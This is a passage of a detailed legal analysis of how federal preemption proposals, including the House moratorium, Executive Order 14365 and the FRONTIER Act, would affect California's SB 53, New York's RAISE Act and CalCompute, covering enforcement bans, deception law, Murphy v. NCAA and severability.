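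Under section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. It has long applied this test to promises that companies made voluntarily. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, an early web-hosting company, of misleading members about what it did with their personal information, and GeoCities settled. The same theory would apply to a developer that promised outside testing and didn't arrange any. A ban on state laws would not affect the commission's power to enforce section 5.

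Neither state's general deception statute mentions AI, so both clearly fall within the FRONTIER Act's exception for general laws. Each of the four exceptions in section 9(c)(2) applies independently, and the condition about developers limits only the paragraph that contains it, so the list does not restrict states to using consumer-protection law against deployers. Read literally, the House moratorium's exceptions would not have protected a general deception statute, so a state would have had to argue that such a law does not regulate AI models. That argument is good, and commentators at the time assumed its conclusion was correct.

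A developer might also argue that only the federal government can police a framework that federal law requires. *Altria* weakens this argument somewhat. The cigarette company argued that the FTC's long supervision of tar and nicotine figures preempted the smokers' suit, but the Court disagreed because the commission had never authorised the "light" claims. By that reasoning, a state could sue over a false claim in a federal framework unless Commerce had required those words.

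California could not, however, use its general statute to recreate SB 53's requirements. Massachusetts's cigarette-advertising rules and the fare-advertising guidelines in *Morales* also rested on general consumer-protection laws, and the Supreme Court held both preempted. Rules from the attorney general on what AI developers must disclose would target developers, whatever statute they were based on. Settlements are less clear. If a developer settled a deception case by agreeing to publish its risk assessments for ten years, it could later claim that the resulting order was preempted as an "order" targeting an AI developer. A court would probably distinguish an order that remedies a proven lie from one that imposes SB 53's duties indirectly.

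### Where deception law runs out

Laws against deception work poorly against silence. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company for not disclosing that a coming international limit on sulphur in fuel threatened its oil-storage business. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the securities-fraud ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't mention it makes a pure omission, while one who admits only to having had dessert tells a half-truth.

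General consumer law is somewhat more open to claims based on silence. In 1995, New York's highest court let a section 349 claim proceed against a bank that had not told two union funds that their savings accounts would earn no interest on balances above $100,000. The court reasoned that a business can deceive customers by withholding important information that only the business has. A developer that knows its model helps people make biological weapons has such information. But the danger falls mostly on people who are not its customers, and it is uncertain whether a subscriber who uses the model to draft emails would count as deceived.

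The table compares the bans with the general laws likely to substitute for them, assuming a large developer. It omits the duty to publish, which the general laws do not contain.

| What the developer does | State bans | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) | General deception law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in a transparency report that a model passed a biology test it failed | Violation | Violation, if knowing | Probably a violation |
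| Claims falsely in its framework that outsiders test every model | Violation | Not covered | Probably a violation, if customers would care |
| Leaves a framework online after it has stopped following it | Probably a violation | Not covered | Probably a violation |
| Tells state legislators that it has fixed a danger it hasn't fixed | Violation | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Takes its framework down and publishes nothing | No violation | Not covered | Probably not covered |

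The state bans on false safety statements do not cover a developer that says nothing, either. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address silence by requiring developers to publish safety information, so losing that requirement would matter more than losing the bans.

The general laws can also require an injury. Public prosecutors in California don't have to prove that anyone lost money, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show a loss of money or property. California courts interpret this requirement fairly generously. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, since they would not otherwise have bought them. New York courts are stricter with private plaintiffs. In *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999), smokers sought refunds because the companies had hidden how addictive nicotine was, and the court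 held that being deceived into a purchase is not by itself an injury. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of a false safety claim might therefore be able to sue in California but not in New York.

Vague claims are also hard to challenge under deception law, because courts generally treat a boast such as "safety is our highest priority" as sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. SB 53 makes it harder for developers to rely on such vagueness because it lists subjects they must address. If only deception law applied, a developer could lower its legal risk by replacing a precise threshold with a general assurance, or by publishing nothing on the subject.

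## What a ban on enforcement does to attorney-general penalty suits

The House moratorium would have left SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place but barred California and New York from enforcing them for ten years. Both acts rely mainly on penalty suits by the state attorney general, so companies would have lost most of their legal reason to comply. None of the federal texts directly covers what would have happened to a suit already in court, or whether a state could have sued afterward over what companies did during the ten years.

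### Adopting, enforcing and voiding

A ban on adopting a law stops a legislature or agency from making it, while a ban on enforcing a law leaves it in place but stops officials from acting on it. If Congress instead declares a state law void, companies no longer have any duty under it.

| Text | What a state may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium | Enforce | Ten years |
| Senate compromise | Enforce, if it took the new broadband money | Five years |
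| Executive Order 14365 | Nothing directly; a grant agreement could bar enforcement | While the grant runs |
| Great American AI Act draft | Establish, keep in effect or enforce | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Adopt or enforce | No end date |

None of these texts uses the word "void". The June draft comes closest to voiding state laws, because a law that a state may not keep in effect presumably imposes no duties.

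The House text of the moratorium, which *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces, bars only enforcement. California could have passed an AI law in 2030 and set it to begin in 2035, when the ban would have expired. Commentators often described the moratorium as broader than this. IAPP called it a ban on states "enacting and enforcing" AI rules, and Hung wrote that it cut off the possibility of new laws.

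### Who can sue, and for how much

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it.

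New York's clause covers the same four failures. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three serious violations could cost a company up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

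DIGIT, New York's oversight office, cannot sue for these penalties, though it can pass incident reports to the attorney general. It can impose penalties itself only for missing or false disclosure statements and unpaid fees. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the rate at $1,000 a day, so a company that went a year without filing would owe $365,000.

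Neither penalty clause mentions injunctions. An attorney general seeking a court order to make a company publish its framework would probably have to use a general statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law or section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated illegal conduct in business.

New York expressly rules out a private right to sue under its act, while California only reserves the penalty to the attorney general. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money sue over "unlawful" business practices, and in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit over violations of a federal banking statute that gave individuals no right to sue. A customer could try the same with SB 53, though a developer would argue that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce it. Employees can sue under the whistleblower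 chapter. A court can order temporary relief for them, which under AGORA's text an appeal does not suspend.

A ban on a "State" enforcing its law could also stop private suits. The Airline Deregulation Act's ban is worded that way, yet in *American Airlines v. Wolens* it blocked customers' consumer-fraud claims. By that reasoning, a private plaintiff who asks a court to apply SB 53 is asking California to enforce it. The ban would reach whistleblower suits only if employment rules count as regulating AI models.

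### Suits before, during and after a ban

The House moratorium would have started on 4 July 2025, before either act took effect, so there could have been no earlier violations to punish. Violations could predate a ban passed now, because SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The table shows the likely results under each of the three wordings for a large developer that breaks its own framework, assuming Congress enacted the wording on 1 March 2027 and a court found that the ban covered a company's duty to follow its framework.

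| Event | "Enforce" for ten years (House) | "Keep in effect or enforce" for three years (June draft) | "Adopt or enforce" with no end date (FRONTIER Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California sues on 1 December 2026 | Suit probably pauses until March 2037 | Suit probably pauses until March 2030 | Suit probably ends |
| Company breaks its framework on 1 February 2027; no suit yet | States can probably sue after the ban | States can probably sue after the ban | States probably can't sue |
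| Company breaks its framework on 1 June 2028 | Unclear | Probably no violation | No violation |

The FRONTIER Act column is based on the assumption that the word "new" does not exempt the existing state acts from preemption. If it does exempt them, California and New York could keep suing as before. California could perhaps also raise its maximum penalty, because a larger fine for breaking an old duty is arguably not a new "substantive obligation".

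#### A suit already in court

Congress has sometimes dealt with pending suits expressly. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which shields gun makers from many lawsuits, ordered courts to dismiss covered pending suits "immediately". In 2008 a federal appeals court relied on the act to end a suit that New York City had filed against gun makers in 2000. None of the AI texts has a similar sentence.

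An attorney general could argue that this silence means the ban does not affect existing suits, since courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress makes that clear (*Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, 1994). The developer could answer that the ban applies to what the state does now, and that asking a judge to impose a penalty is enforcement no matter when the company broke the law.

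*Hamm v. Rock Hill* (1964) helps the developer. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act while Black demonstrators were appealing trespass convictions for refusing to leave segregated lunch counters. The Supreme Court held that the act ended the prosecutions, even though the sit-ins came first. The act gave people a right to the service the demonstrators had sought, so their case was stronger than the developer's would be under a bare ban on enforcement. Still, the developer would probably win because of the word "enforce" in the ban.

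A temporary ban would not require a court to dismiss the suit. California normally requires a plaintiff to bring a case to trial within five years, but time when a court has paused the case does not count toward that limit. The evidence would still age, and employees who knew why the company had ignored its framework might have left years before the trial.

#### A violation before the ban

If the state hasn't sued when the ban begins, the deadline for suing could pass before the ban ends. SB 53 sets no deadline. California's general limit for the state's penalty suits is one year (Code of Civil Procedure section 340). New York's general limit for suits over penalties created by statute is three years (Civil Practice Law and Rules section 214).

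California and New York both pause the statute of limitations while a "statutory prohibition" prevents someone from suing, under section 356 of California's Code of Civil Procedure and section 204 of New York's Civil Practice Law and Rules. New York's highest court held in 2019 that the automatic stay in a federal bankruptcy case is such a prohibition. A federal ban on enforcement would probably be one too, if courts agreed that filing a penalty suit is enforcement.

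If the limitations period were paused during the ban, California could sue over the violation of 1 February 2027 until 1 February 2038 under the House wording, and New York could sue until 1 February 2040. If the period kept running, the deadlines would be 1 February 2028 and 1 February 2030, and even the three-year ban in the June draft would last beyond both deadlines.

The rule might not help a state that gave up enforcement voluntarily, such as through a grant agreement under Executive Order 14365. A contract is not a statutory prohibition, so California's one-year limit could expire during the grant. The Senate compromise raises a similar problem because its pause was also a condition of receiving federal money.

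#### A violation during the ban

The House text bars states from enforcing their laws "during the 10-year period". A suit filed in April 2037 would come after that period, and the state law would have stayed on the books throughout. Read literally, the moratorium would let a state collect penalties, once the ban ended, for violations committed at any time during the ten years.

A company that released ten frontier models during the ban without publishing transparency reports could owe up to $10 million in California and $28 million in New York. The New York figure assumes one first violation and nine later ones, but the act doesn't specify whether a violation counts as the first if no court has ruled on it. A cautious company would therefore keep complying during the ban, which would defeat the sponsors' aim of sparing companies from 50 different state regimes.

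SB 53 may itself rule out suits filed after the ban over conduct during it. Under section 5(e), the act "shall not apply" where federal law preempts it, so a developer could argue that the act imposed no duties on it during the ban. California would reply that a ban on enforcement preempts only enforcement. New York's act has no equivalent clause, so the same federal ban could have different results in the two states.

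A similar question arose in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). A company made a takeover bid while a federal court order barred Illinois from enforcing its takeover law, and the state planned to seek penalties if it won on appeal. Justice John Paul Stevens thought the order gave the company no immunity for what it did while the order was in force. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought it did. The Court struck down the Illinois law without deciding the point. Congress, unlike a trial judge, clearly can grant immunity, so the question is whether a ban on enforcement does so.

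#### An office that can still receive reports

Under a ban on enforcement alone, California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT could stay open, accept reports and publish their annual summaries. A company that stopped reporting would face no penalty while the ban lasted.

*Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009) supports a distinction between supervision and enforcement. Federal law limits who may supervise national banks, and New York's attorney general wanted to investigate their lending. The Supreme Court held that he could sue the banks under state law but could not subpoena their records on his own authority, because that was supervision. A ban on enforcing state AI laws would do roughly the reverse, leaving states able to supervise developers but not sue them under those laws. A developer could still object to any demand for information backed by a penalty.

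New York's office, DIGIT, has a further problem because large developers fund the programme. DIGIT could still bill them, but penalising them for refusing to pay would almost certainly be enforcement, so taxpayers might have to cover the cost. DIGIT could also keep publishing its list of companies that had filed, so anyone could see which large developers were missing.

If a state can sue after the ban ends, a company's voluntary reports could also become evidence against it. An incident report from 2030 could help prove a violation in a 2037 lawsuit. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to report nothing, so the state would lose information as well as penalties.

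### *Murphy v. NCAA* and orders to the states

The Constitution lets Congress regulate people and companies but not give orders to state governments. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make states choose between taking ownership of radioactive waste and regulating it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not require local police to run background checks on handgun buyers.

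*Murphy* extended the principle to orders not to act. A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for a state to "authorize" sports betting. New Jersey repealed parts of its sports-betting ban in 2014, and the college and professional sports leagues sued. The Court sided with the state, comparing the federal law to a system in which "federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers" to block votes. It rejected the argument that Congress may forbid states to legislate as long as it doesn't force them to, calling the distinction "empty".

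The leagues also argued that the federal law was ordinary preemption. The Court answered that a preemption provision must exercise a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors, either by restricting what they do or by giving them rights. The 1992 provision neither restricted private betting businesses nor gave them rights.

#### The argument against the moratorium

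The House moratorium addresses only states and their subdivisions. It imposes no duties on AI developers and does not mention any rights they have. Hung argues that it went beyond displacing conflicting state law and removed the states from the subject without substituting any federal oversight. While the bill was before the House, critics argued in a letter to Congress, quoted by IAPP, that the moratorium was probably at odds with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to Congress.

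The lack of a federal rule matters because ordinary preemption involves a conflict between state and federal law. If Congress has made no rule for AI developers, a critic can argue that the only federal law SB 53 conflicts with is the ban on enforcing it.

#### The reply

The airline act also addresses states, but *Murphy* read it as giving airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct subject only to certain (federal) constraints". Defenders of the moratorium would say it gives AI companies the same kind of right.

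The comparison is imperfect because airlines still had a federal regulator when Congress stopped the states from regulating their fares. AI developers would have had only general federal laws, such as the ban on deceptive business practices. But *Murphy* does not require Congress to replace the state rules with federal ones. A provision that gives private parties rights is enough. Congress may also decide that nobody should regulate something. The Supreme Court wrote in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983) that such a decision can have "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate". The Internet Tax Freedom Act, for example, barred some state taxes without replacing them with a federal tax.

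Another difference is that the sports-betting law kept state restrictions on private companies in place, whereas the moratorium would have freed companies from restrictions. The reply therefore seems stronger than the objection as applied to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The reply fails where the moratorium would have stopped a state from enforcing rules on its own agencies' use of AI, because private companies don't need a right to be free of those rules.

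If the moratorium is valid because it gave developers a right to operate free of state AI rules for ten years, states probably could not sue later over violations during the ban, despite the moratorium's literal wording. A fine would punish developers for using that right. The states could argue that developers only had a right not to be sued before 2037, but that is closer to a bare order to state officials, which *Murphy* forbids.

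The FRONTIER Act is much less vulnerable to a *Murphy* challenge than the moratorium was. Its ban on adopting state laws looks more like an order to a legislature, but the bill also imposes detailed federal duties on developers and protects state rules on government use of AI.

### State suits under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act displaced the state duties, an attorney general could still sue a developer for breaking the federal ones. The Act's July 2026 text lets a state attorney general who has opted in to receive federal reports seek up to $1 million per violation, and it counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A large developer that failed to publish a framework for 100 days could owe up to $100 million. Under SB 53, the same failure would probably be one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

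The federal suit has other advantages for a state. It can reach every frontier developer, including those not subject to penalties under the state acts, and the attorney general can ask for an injunction. The bill sets no deadline for suing, so the general five-year federal limit for penalty suits would apply, compared with one year in California. No state has to take part, so the arrangement doesn't raise the problem in *Murphy*.

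States would have less control over these suits than over their own. Under the part of the bill on transparency and incident reports:

- The state must send the US attorney general and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a copy of its complaint before filing, or when it files if earlier notice isn't feasible.
- The US attorney general can join the case and appeal the result.
- If the federal government has already sued over a violation, the state can't sue the same defendant over it until that case ends.
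- If the federal government sues later, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. It can resume if a court dismisses the federal claims "without a binding resolution on the merits".

An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore file its own suit and agree to a small penalty. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution, the state's case would not resume. The bill doesn't require the federal government to consult the state before settling.

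The right to sue also depends on opting in. If the Commerce Department never wrote the optional regulations on how to opt in, a developer could argue that no state could sue.

The bill doesn't say whether a state keeps the penalties it wins. It also doesn't limit a state to violations that affect its own residents, so an attorney general in Ohio could apparently sue a San Francisco developer over a missing framework. Several states could sue over the same violation at once, each seeking up to $1 million a day, unless the federal government steps in.

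States would have no part in enforcing the bill's strongest power. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Only the US attorney general could sue to enforce such an order.

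## CalCompute and the exceptions for computing power and AI adoption

SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give researchers and others access to computing power for AI work. This part of the act puts no duties on AI developers, so none of the federal proposals would clearly block it. It currently has no legal effect because it depends on funding that the state has apparently not provided.

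### What the act sets up

Section 3 of SB 53, as enacted, creates a consortium within California's Government Operations Agency to write a plan for creating and running the CalCompute cluster. The consortium would not build the cluster itself. The law calls this plan a "framework", but it is unrelated to a developer's safety framework.

The consortium has 14 unpaid members. The agency's secretary appoints four members from universities and national laboratories, as well as four technology experts. The speaker of the Assembly appoints three from labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates.

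CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it. The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it. The agency must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The report must cover seven subjects, including existing computing infrastructure, costs and possible funding, governance, and who may use the cluster.

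The last subdivision of California Government Code section 11546.8 makes the section operative "only upon an appropriation" for its purposes. Until then, nobody has to appoint the consortium or meet the deadline.

### Where the project stood in late 2026

The UC CalCompute Coalition, a community group campaigning for the cluster, wrote in *What the Consortium Does* (May 2026) that the state had not yet appointed the consortium and could not do so without an appropriation. Daniel Romo told StateScoop that the state then left CalCompute out of its budget at a review that month (*California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace*, 2026). Romo directs the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, which an independent group organised as a replacement. He said the agency gave the group its "blessing". The consortium includes researchers from seven California universities and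 New York's Empire AI.

The effort has had little money. In July a non-profit called CalCompute, apparently the same group under another name, sought about $3,700 from private donors for language models and $10,000 for computing. It stated that it was not a government agency. It planned to finish its cost analysis in September, its governance recommendations in October and its workforce recommendations in December. In August the state's list of agency reports showed the deadline but no filing (Government Operations Agency, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*). StateScoop reported on 1 December that the group still expected to publish by 1 January.

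The group's report may be useful to lawmakers, but it will not be the report SB 53 describes, because its writers are not the 14 members the act tells officials to appoint. If the Legislature funds CalCompute in 2027, the statutory deadline will already have passed, so lawmakers would probably need to set a new one.

Funding for CalCompute looks somewhat more likely than it did in May. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported it during his campaign, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Government Operations Agency's November report on AI safety also recommended establishing CalCompute and paying for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations, which audit AI systems. The surcharge would raise preemption problems that a plain appropriation would not.

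### Why it differs from the rest of SB 53

SB 53's main provisions require or prohibit certain conduct by companies, but its CalCompute section imposes duties only on state bodies. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to CalCompute, though it exempts the existing Empire AI cluster from the act's requirements.

A federal ban on state laws that regulate AI, or that impose obligations on developers, would therefore displace little in the CalCompute section. A company would also find it hard to bring a case. A commercial cloud provider might lose customers to a subsidised public cluster, but the federal texts are meant to protect companies from state rules, not from state competition.

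If Congress barred states from running such clusters, the ban would probably conflict with *Murphy v. NCAA*. Congress can apply a general law to states and private companies alike, as the Supreme Court held in *Reno v. Condon* (2000), a case about the sale of drivers' personal data, but a ban on public computing clusters would apply only to governments.

### The House moratorium's exception for adoption

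The House moratorium exempted laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to ease the deployment or operation of AI, provided they met its conditions on requirements and fees. CalCompute fits the purpose part of this exception unusually well. Its statute requires the consortium to plan a cluster that promotes the "development and deployment" of AI. The statute specifies AI that is safe and ethical, among other qualities, which favours some kinds of AI but does not restrict the others.

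The effect requirement is harder to apply because CalCompute is unfunded and so has no effect yet. A court would probably consider what the section would do once the state funded it. CalCompute should not need the exception anyway, because giving researchers computing time does not limit, restrict or otherwise regulate AI models.

#### The whole act or each provision

If a court judged the purpose and effect of SB 53 as a whole, CalCompute would not bring the disclosure duties within the exception. SB 53's findings give "more transparency" as the Legislature's intent, and one unfunded section doesn't change that. CalCompute itself could fail to qualify, because the act mainly regulates disclosure. If the court judged each provision separately, CalCompute would qualify, but the safety framework, transparency report and incident reports would not.

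The House text gives some support for judging the act as a whole. Its exception for criminal penalties protects a "provision", while its exception for adoption protects a "law or regulation". The Supreme Court usually presumes that Congress intends such differences (*Russello v. United States*, 1983). California's constitution also limits each statute to one subject, so a developer could argue that the Legislature treated CalCompute and the disclosure duties as parts of one law.

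Judging each provision separately still seems the better approach. In *Arizona v. United States*, the Supreme Court examined four provisions of one state immigration act individually, blocked three and let the fourth take effect. SB 53 also puts CalCompute and the developers' duties in different codes, and only the chapter containing those duties is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

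Judging whole acts would also be easy to exploit. A legislature could attach a ban on medical chatbots to a billion-dollar subsidy for AI in hospitals and claim that the act's primary purpose was adoption. California could protect CalCompute by passing the same text as a separate bill.

Even if the moratorium covered all of SB 53, it would bar only enforcement, and paying a committee to write a report is not enforcement in any usual sense. The Senate compromise would have been riskier for states, because a state that misjudged the question could have lost federal grants.

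### The executive order's exceptions

Executive Order 14365 directs White House officials to draft a federal preemption law. Under Section 8, their recommendation must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure" or on "State government procurement and use of AI". CalCompute clearly falls under the exception for computing infrastructure.

These exceptions give CalCompute almost no legal protection. They limit what White House officials may recommend, but they don't bind Congress. They also don't apply to the order's lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws or the funding penalties. If Commerce listed SB 53 for its disclosure duties, California could lose broadband money even though another part of the act matched an exception.

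The infrastructure exception excludes "generally applicable permitting reforms", so officials can probably still propose federal limits on state permitting rules that slow data centre construction. Such limits would not stop California from owning a data centre.

### Section 9(c)(4) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's July 2026 text preserves state requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". CalCompute may not fit this exception, because when a university researcher trains a model on state-owned computers, the state is supplying hardware and is arguably neither buying nor using an AI system. CalCompute should not need the exception, however, because the bill bars only new substantive obligations on developers, and CalCompute imposes none.

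The exception matters more for the state's AI purchases. StateScoop reports that in June 2026 Newsom announced a contract giving state agencies Anthropic's Claude assistant at half price. Under section 9(c)(4), California could require a developer to publish a safety framework as a condition of such a contract, even if federal law stopped the state from imposing that requirement on all large developers. Cities and counties have a weaker claim to the exception. Its opening words cover political subdivisions, but the item itself mentions only procurement and use by "State governments".

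The agency's November proposals go beyond what the exception protects. They call for independent researchers to use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems. Researchers could test a model whose weights are public or one that a developer volunteered. But the bill bars states from imposing audit duties, expressly including any requirement that a developer "provide access to an AI model" for an assessment, so California could not make a company hand over an unreleased model.

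The proposed surcharge to fund CalCompute could fail for a similar reason, even if the federal law never mentions CalCompute. The surcharge assumes that developers pay auditors, and the bill would bar California from requiring new audits. The state might try to collect it on fees paid to federally licensed verifiers instead. Developers would call that a new obligation connected to auditing, and the surcharge would be more vulnerable to this objection if the law made developers pay it rather than auditors. The House moratorium's exception would not protect the surcharge, because it excluded special fees on AI.

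### When the state acts as a buyer or owner

Under the market-participant doctrine, courts generally do not treat a state as regulating when it buys services or manages its property as a private business would. In *Building and Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders and Contractors* (1993), known as *Boston Harbor*, a Massachusetts agency cleaning up the harbour required its contractors to accept a labour agreement under which unions would not strike during the project. Non-union contractors argued that federal labour law preempted the requirement. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a private owner could have made the same deal to get the work done on time.

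*Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986) shows the limit of a state's freedom to choose its suppliers. Wisconsin barred any company that had violated federal labour law three times within five years from selling to the state for three years. The state argued that it was only choosing its suppliers, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that federal law preempted the rule. Wisconsin was using its purchases to punish companies for conduct unrelated to the goods it bought.

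Building and running CalCompute counts as proprietary activity under *Boston Harbor*, as do rules that protect the cluster, such as security checks on its users. Conditions on what users do elsewhere are more likely to be preempted. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008), the Court held that federal labour law preempted a California rule against using state grants to campaign for or against unions. The rule governed only the state's own money, but its purpose was to promote a general labour policy.

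The table applies these cases to five things California might do if the FRONTIER Act displaced its disclosure duties.

| What California does | Market-participant doctrine | Section 9(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Builds CalCompute and offers computing time | Acts as an owner | Not needed |
| Buys chatbots only from developers that publish a safety framework | Probably acts as a buyer, since the framework concerns the product | Applies |
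| Refuses to buy AI from a developer that has repeatedly broken federal reporting rules | Probably regulates, as in *Gould* | Applies on its wording |
| Refuses to buy anything at all from that developer | Regulates | Does not apply to goods other than AI systems |
| Makes CalCompute users publish risk tests of every frontier model they train anywhere | Probably regulates, as in *Brown* | Doubtful |

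The exception would therefore protect some purchasing rules that the doctrine would not, but it limits only the ban in section 9. A developer excluded from state contracts for breaking federal rules could still argue, as Gould did, that the state had added its own punishment to a federal enforcement system.

The doctrine is also a presumption about what Congress intended, so a clear enough statute can override it. The House moratorium's use of the word "regulating" would have helped the states, because *Boston Harbor* distinguishes regulation from ownership and purchasing. This distinction could have protected state purchasing rules even though the moratorium had no general exception for procurement.

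### Federal money

The market-participant doctrine does not protect a state from conditions it accepts in return for federal funds. If CalCompute relied on federal research grants, California could become more exposed to those conditions. Executive Order 14365 directs agencies to consider requiring states to suspend conflicting AI laws while a grant runs. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a funding condition must be clear and related to the programme's purpose. An agency could more easily connect SB 53 to a grant for AI computing than to most other grants.

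The Senate compromise would have offered a similar trade, because its new broadband money was for AI infrastructure, which might have included a cluster like CalCompute.

Placing CalCompute within the University of California would make the university the recipient of any grant. The university could not promise that the state attorney general would stop enforcing SB 53, so a federal agency would probably need an agreement with the state. But the university also has reason to fear federal pressure. In 2025 the administration suspended about $584 million in research grants to its Los Angeles campus in a dispute that was not about AI, and a federal judge later ordered much of the money restored. State appropriations and the private donations that SB 53 allows would avoid federal grant conditions, although AI companies are among the likelier donors.

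## Which provisions would survive if others were preempted

If federal law preempted one duty in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, the others would not automatically become unenforceable. Courts normally displace a state law only as far as federal law requires, then apply state law to decide whether the rest can stand. Both legislatures asked courts to preserve as much of the remaining law as they can. Most realistic preemption rulings would therefore leave a working statute, though in some cases it would do very little.

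### How courts separate the parts

*Dalton v. Little Rock Family Planning Services* (1996) shows that a state provision can survive in some applications even if federal law preempts it in others. Arkansas had barred public funding of abortions except to save the mother's life, while federal Medicaid rules also required states to pay in cases of rape and incest. A lower court blocked the whole state provision, but the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could still apply it to programmes that used only state money, because federal law displaces state law only "to the extent that it actually conflicts" with it. An express preemption clause can also displace state laws that do not conflict with any federal duty, but only those its words cover.

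State law determines whether the rest of a state statute survives, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Leavitt v. Jane L.* (1996). A federal appeals court that is unsure of the answer can ask the state's highest court.

Section 5(a) of SB 53 makes the act's provisions "severable", so if a court holds one invalid, "other provisions or applications that can be given effect without the invalid provision" remain in force. Because the clause covers "applications", a court can stop California from imposing a duty on one company and leave the same duty in force for another.

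Under section 5(e), SB 53 also "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". A court could rely on those words to drop a preempted duty without deciding whether preemption makes a provision "invalid". New York's severability clause, in section 4 of S. 8828, likewise keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes part of it. The RAISE Act has no equivalent of section 5(e), but it does not need one.

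#### California's test

A severability clause is strong evidence of what a legislature wanted, but California courts do not treat it as conclusive. They apply three tests, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Calfarm Insurance v. Deukmejian* (1989) and explained further in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011):

- **Grammatical:** the court can remove the invalid words and leave a coherent text.
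- **Functional:** the remaining provisions are complete in themselves.
- **Volitional:** the legislature would have passed the remaining provisions if it had foreseen the loss.

*Matosantos* concerned two linked laws, one that dissolved local redevelopment agencies and another that let an agency continue if its community made large payments. The court struck down the second law but kept the first because it concluded that the Legislature would have dissolved the agencies anyway.

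#### New York's test

New York courts ask whether the legislature "would have wished the statute to be enforced with the invalid part exsected" (cut out) or would have rejected it altogether. Benjamin Cardozo stated this test in *People ex rel. Alpha Portland Cement v. Knapp* (1920).

In *People v. Viviani* (2021), New York's highest court held that the legislature could not give a state-appointed special prosecutor power that belonged to elected district attorneys. The prosecutor worked within an agency that protects people with special needs. The court removed the power to prosecute and let the agency continue its other work.

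### Four realistic cuts

#### Incident reporting goes and frameworks stay

SB 53 could lose its incident-reporting duty under Representative Trahan's proposed floor, because its reporting deadline is longer than the July bill's, though its framework duty might stand. A court would have to remove individual subdivisions, because striking whole sections would remove more than federal law required. California's section 22757.13 also sets up the channel for confidential summaries of internal-use risk, and New York's section 1422 contains the duty to send those summaries.

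If the reporting duty were preempted, the framework duty would easily pass both states' severability tests. A developer would still have to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the definition of such an incident would remain, since a definition imposes no duty. The provisions that let developers report to a federal agency instead would have no effect, and the annual report on incidents might be almost empty, but neither problem would give a court a reason to strike the framework duty too.

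#### Frameworks go and the ban on false statements stays

If the FRONTIER Act displaced the duty to publish a framework, SB 53 would still prohibit a large developer from misleading people about whether it follows one. The prohibition doesn't depend on the duty. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, so one published voluntarily or under federal law would also count. A company with no framework would have nothing to misdescribe, so the prohibition wouldn't burden it.

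The transparency report depends more on the framework. Without a framework, a large developer would have little to put in the report's risk summaries, but the report would still include the basic facts about the model.

The duty to follow a framework raises the hardest severability question because SB 53 puts it in the same sentence as the duty to publish one. A developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. If the publication duty were preempted, a court could delete "clearly and conspicuously publish." The remaining duty would be complete, because a company can follow an unpublished framework. In *Borikas v. Alameda Unified School District* (2013), a California appeals court removed the phrases in a school tax measure that set different rates for different properties, and kept the tax.

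It is less clear that California's Legislature would have wanted developers to have a duty to follow a private framework, since its findings name transparency as the aim. The duty would probably survive anyway because of the severability clause. New York's legislature might have found a private framework more useful, since it authorized DIGIT to consider requiring developers to send their frameworks to the state. However, the FRONTIER Act's ban could block DIGIT from imposing that requirement.

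#### Penalties go and duties stay

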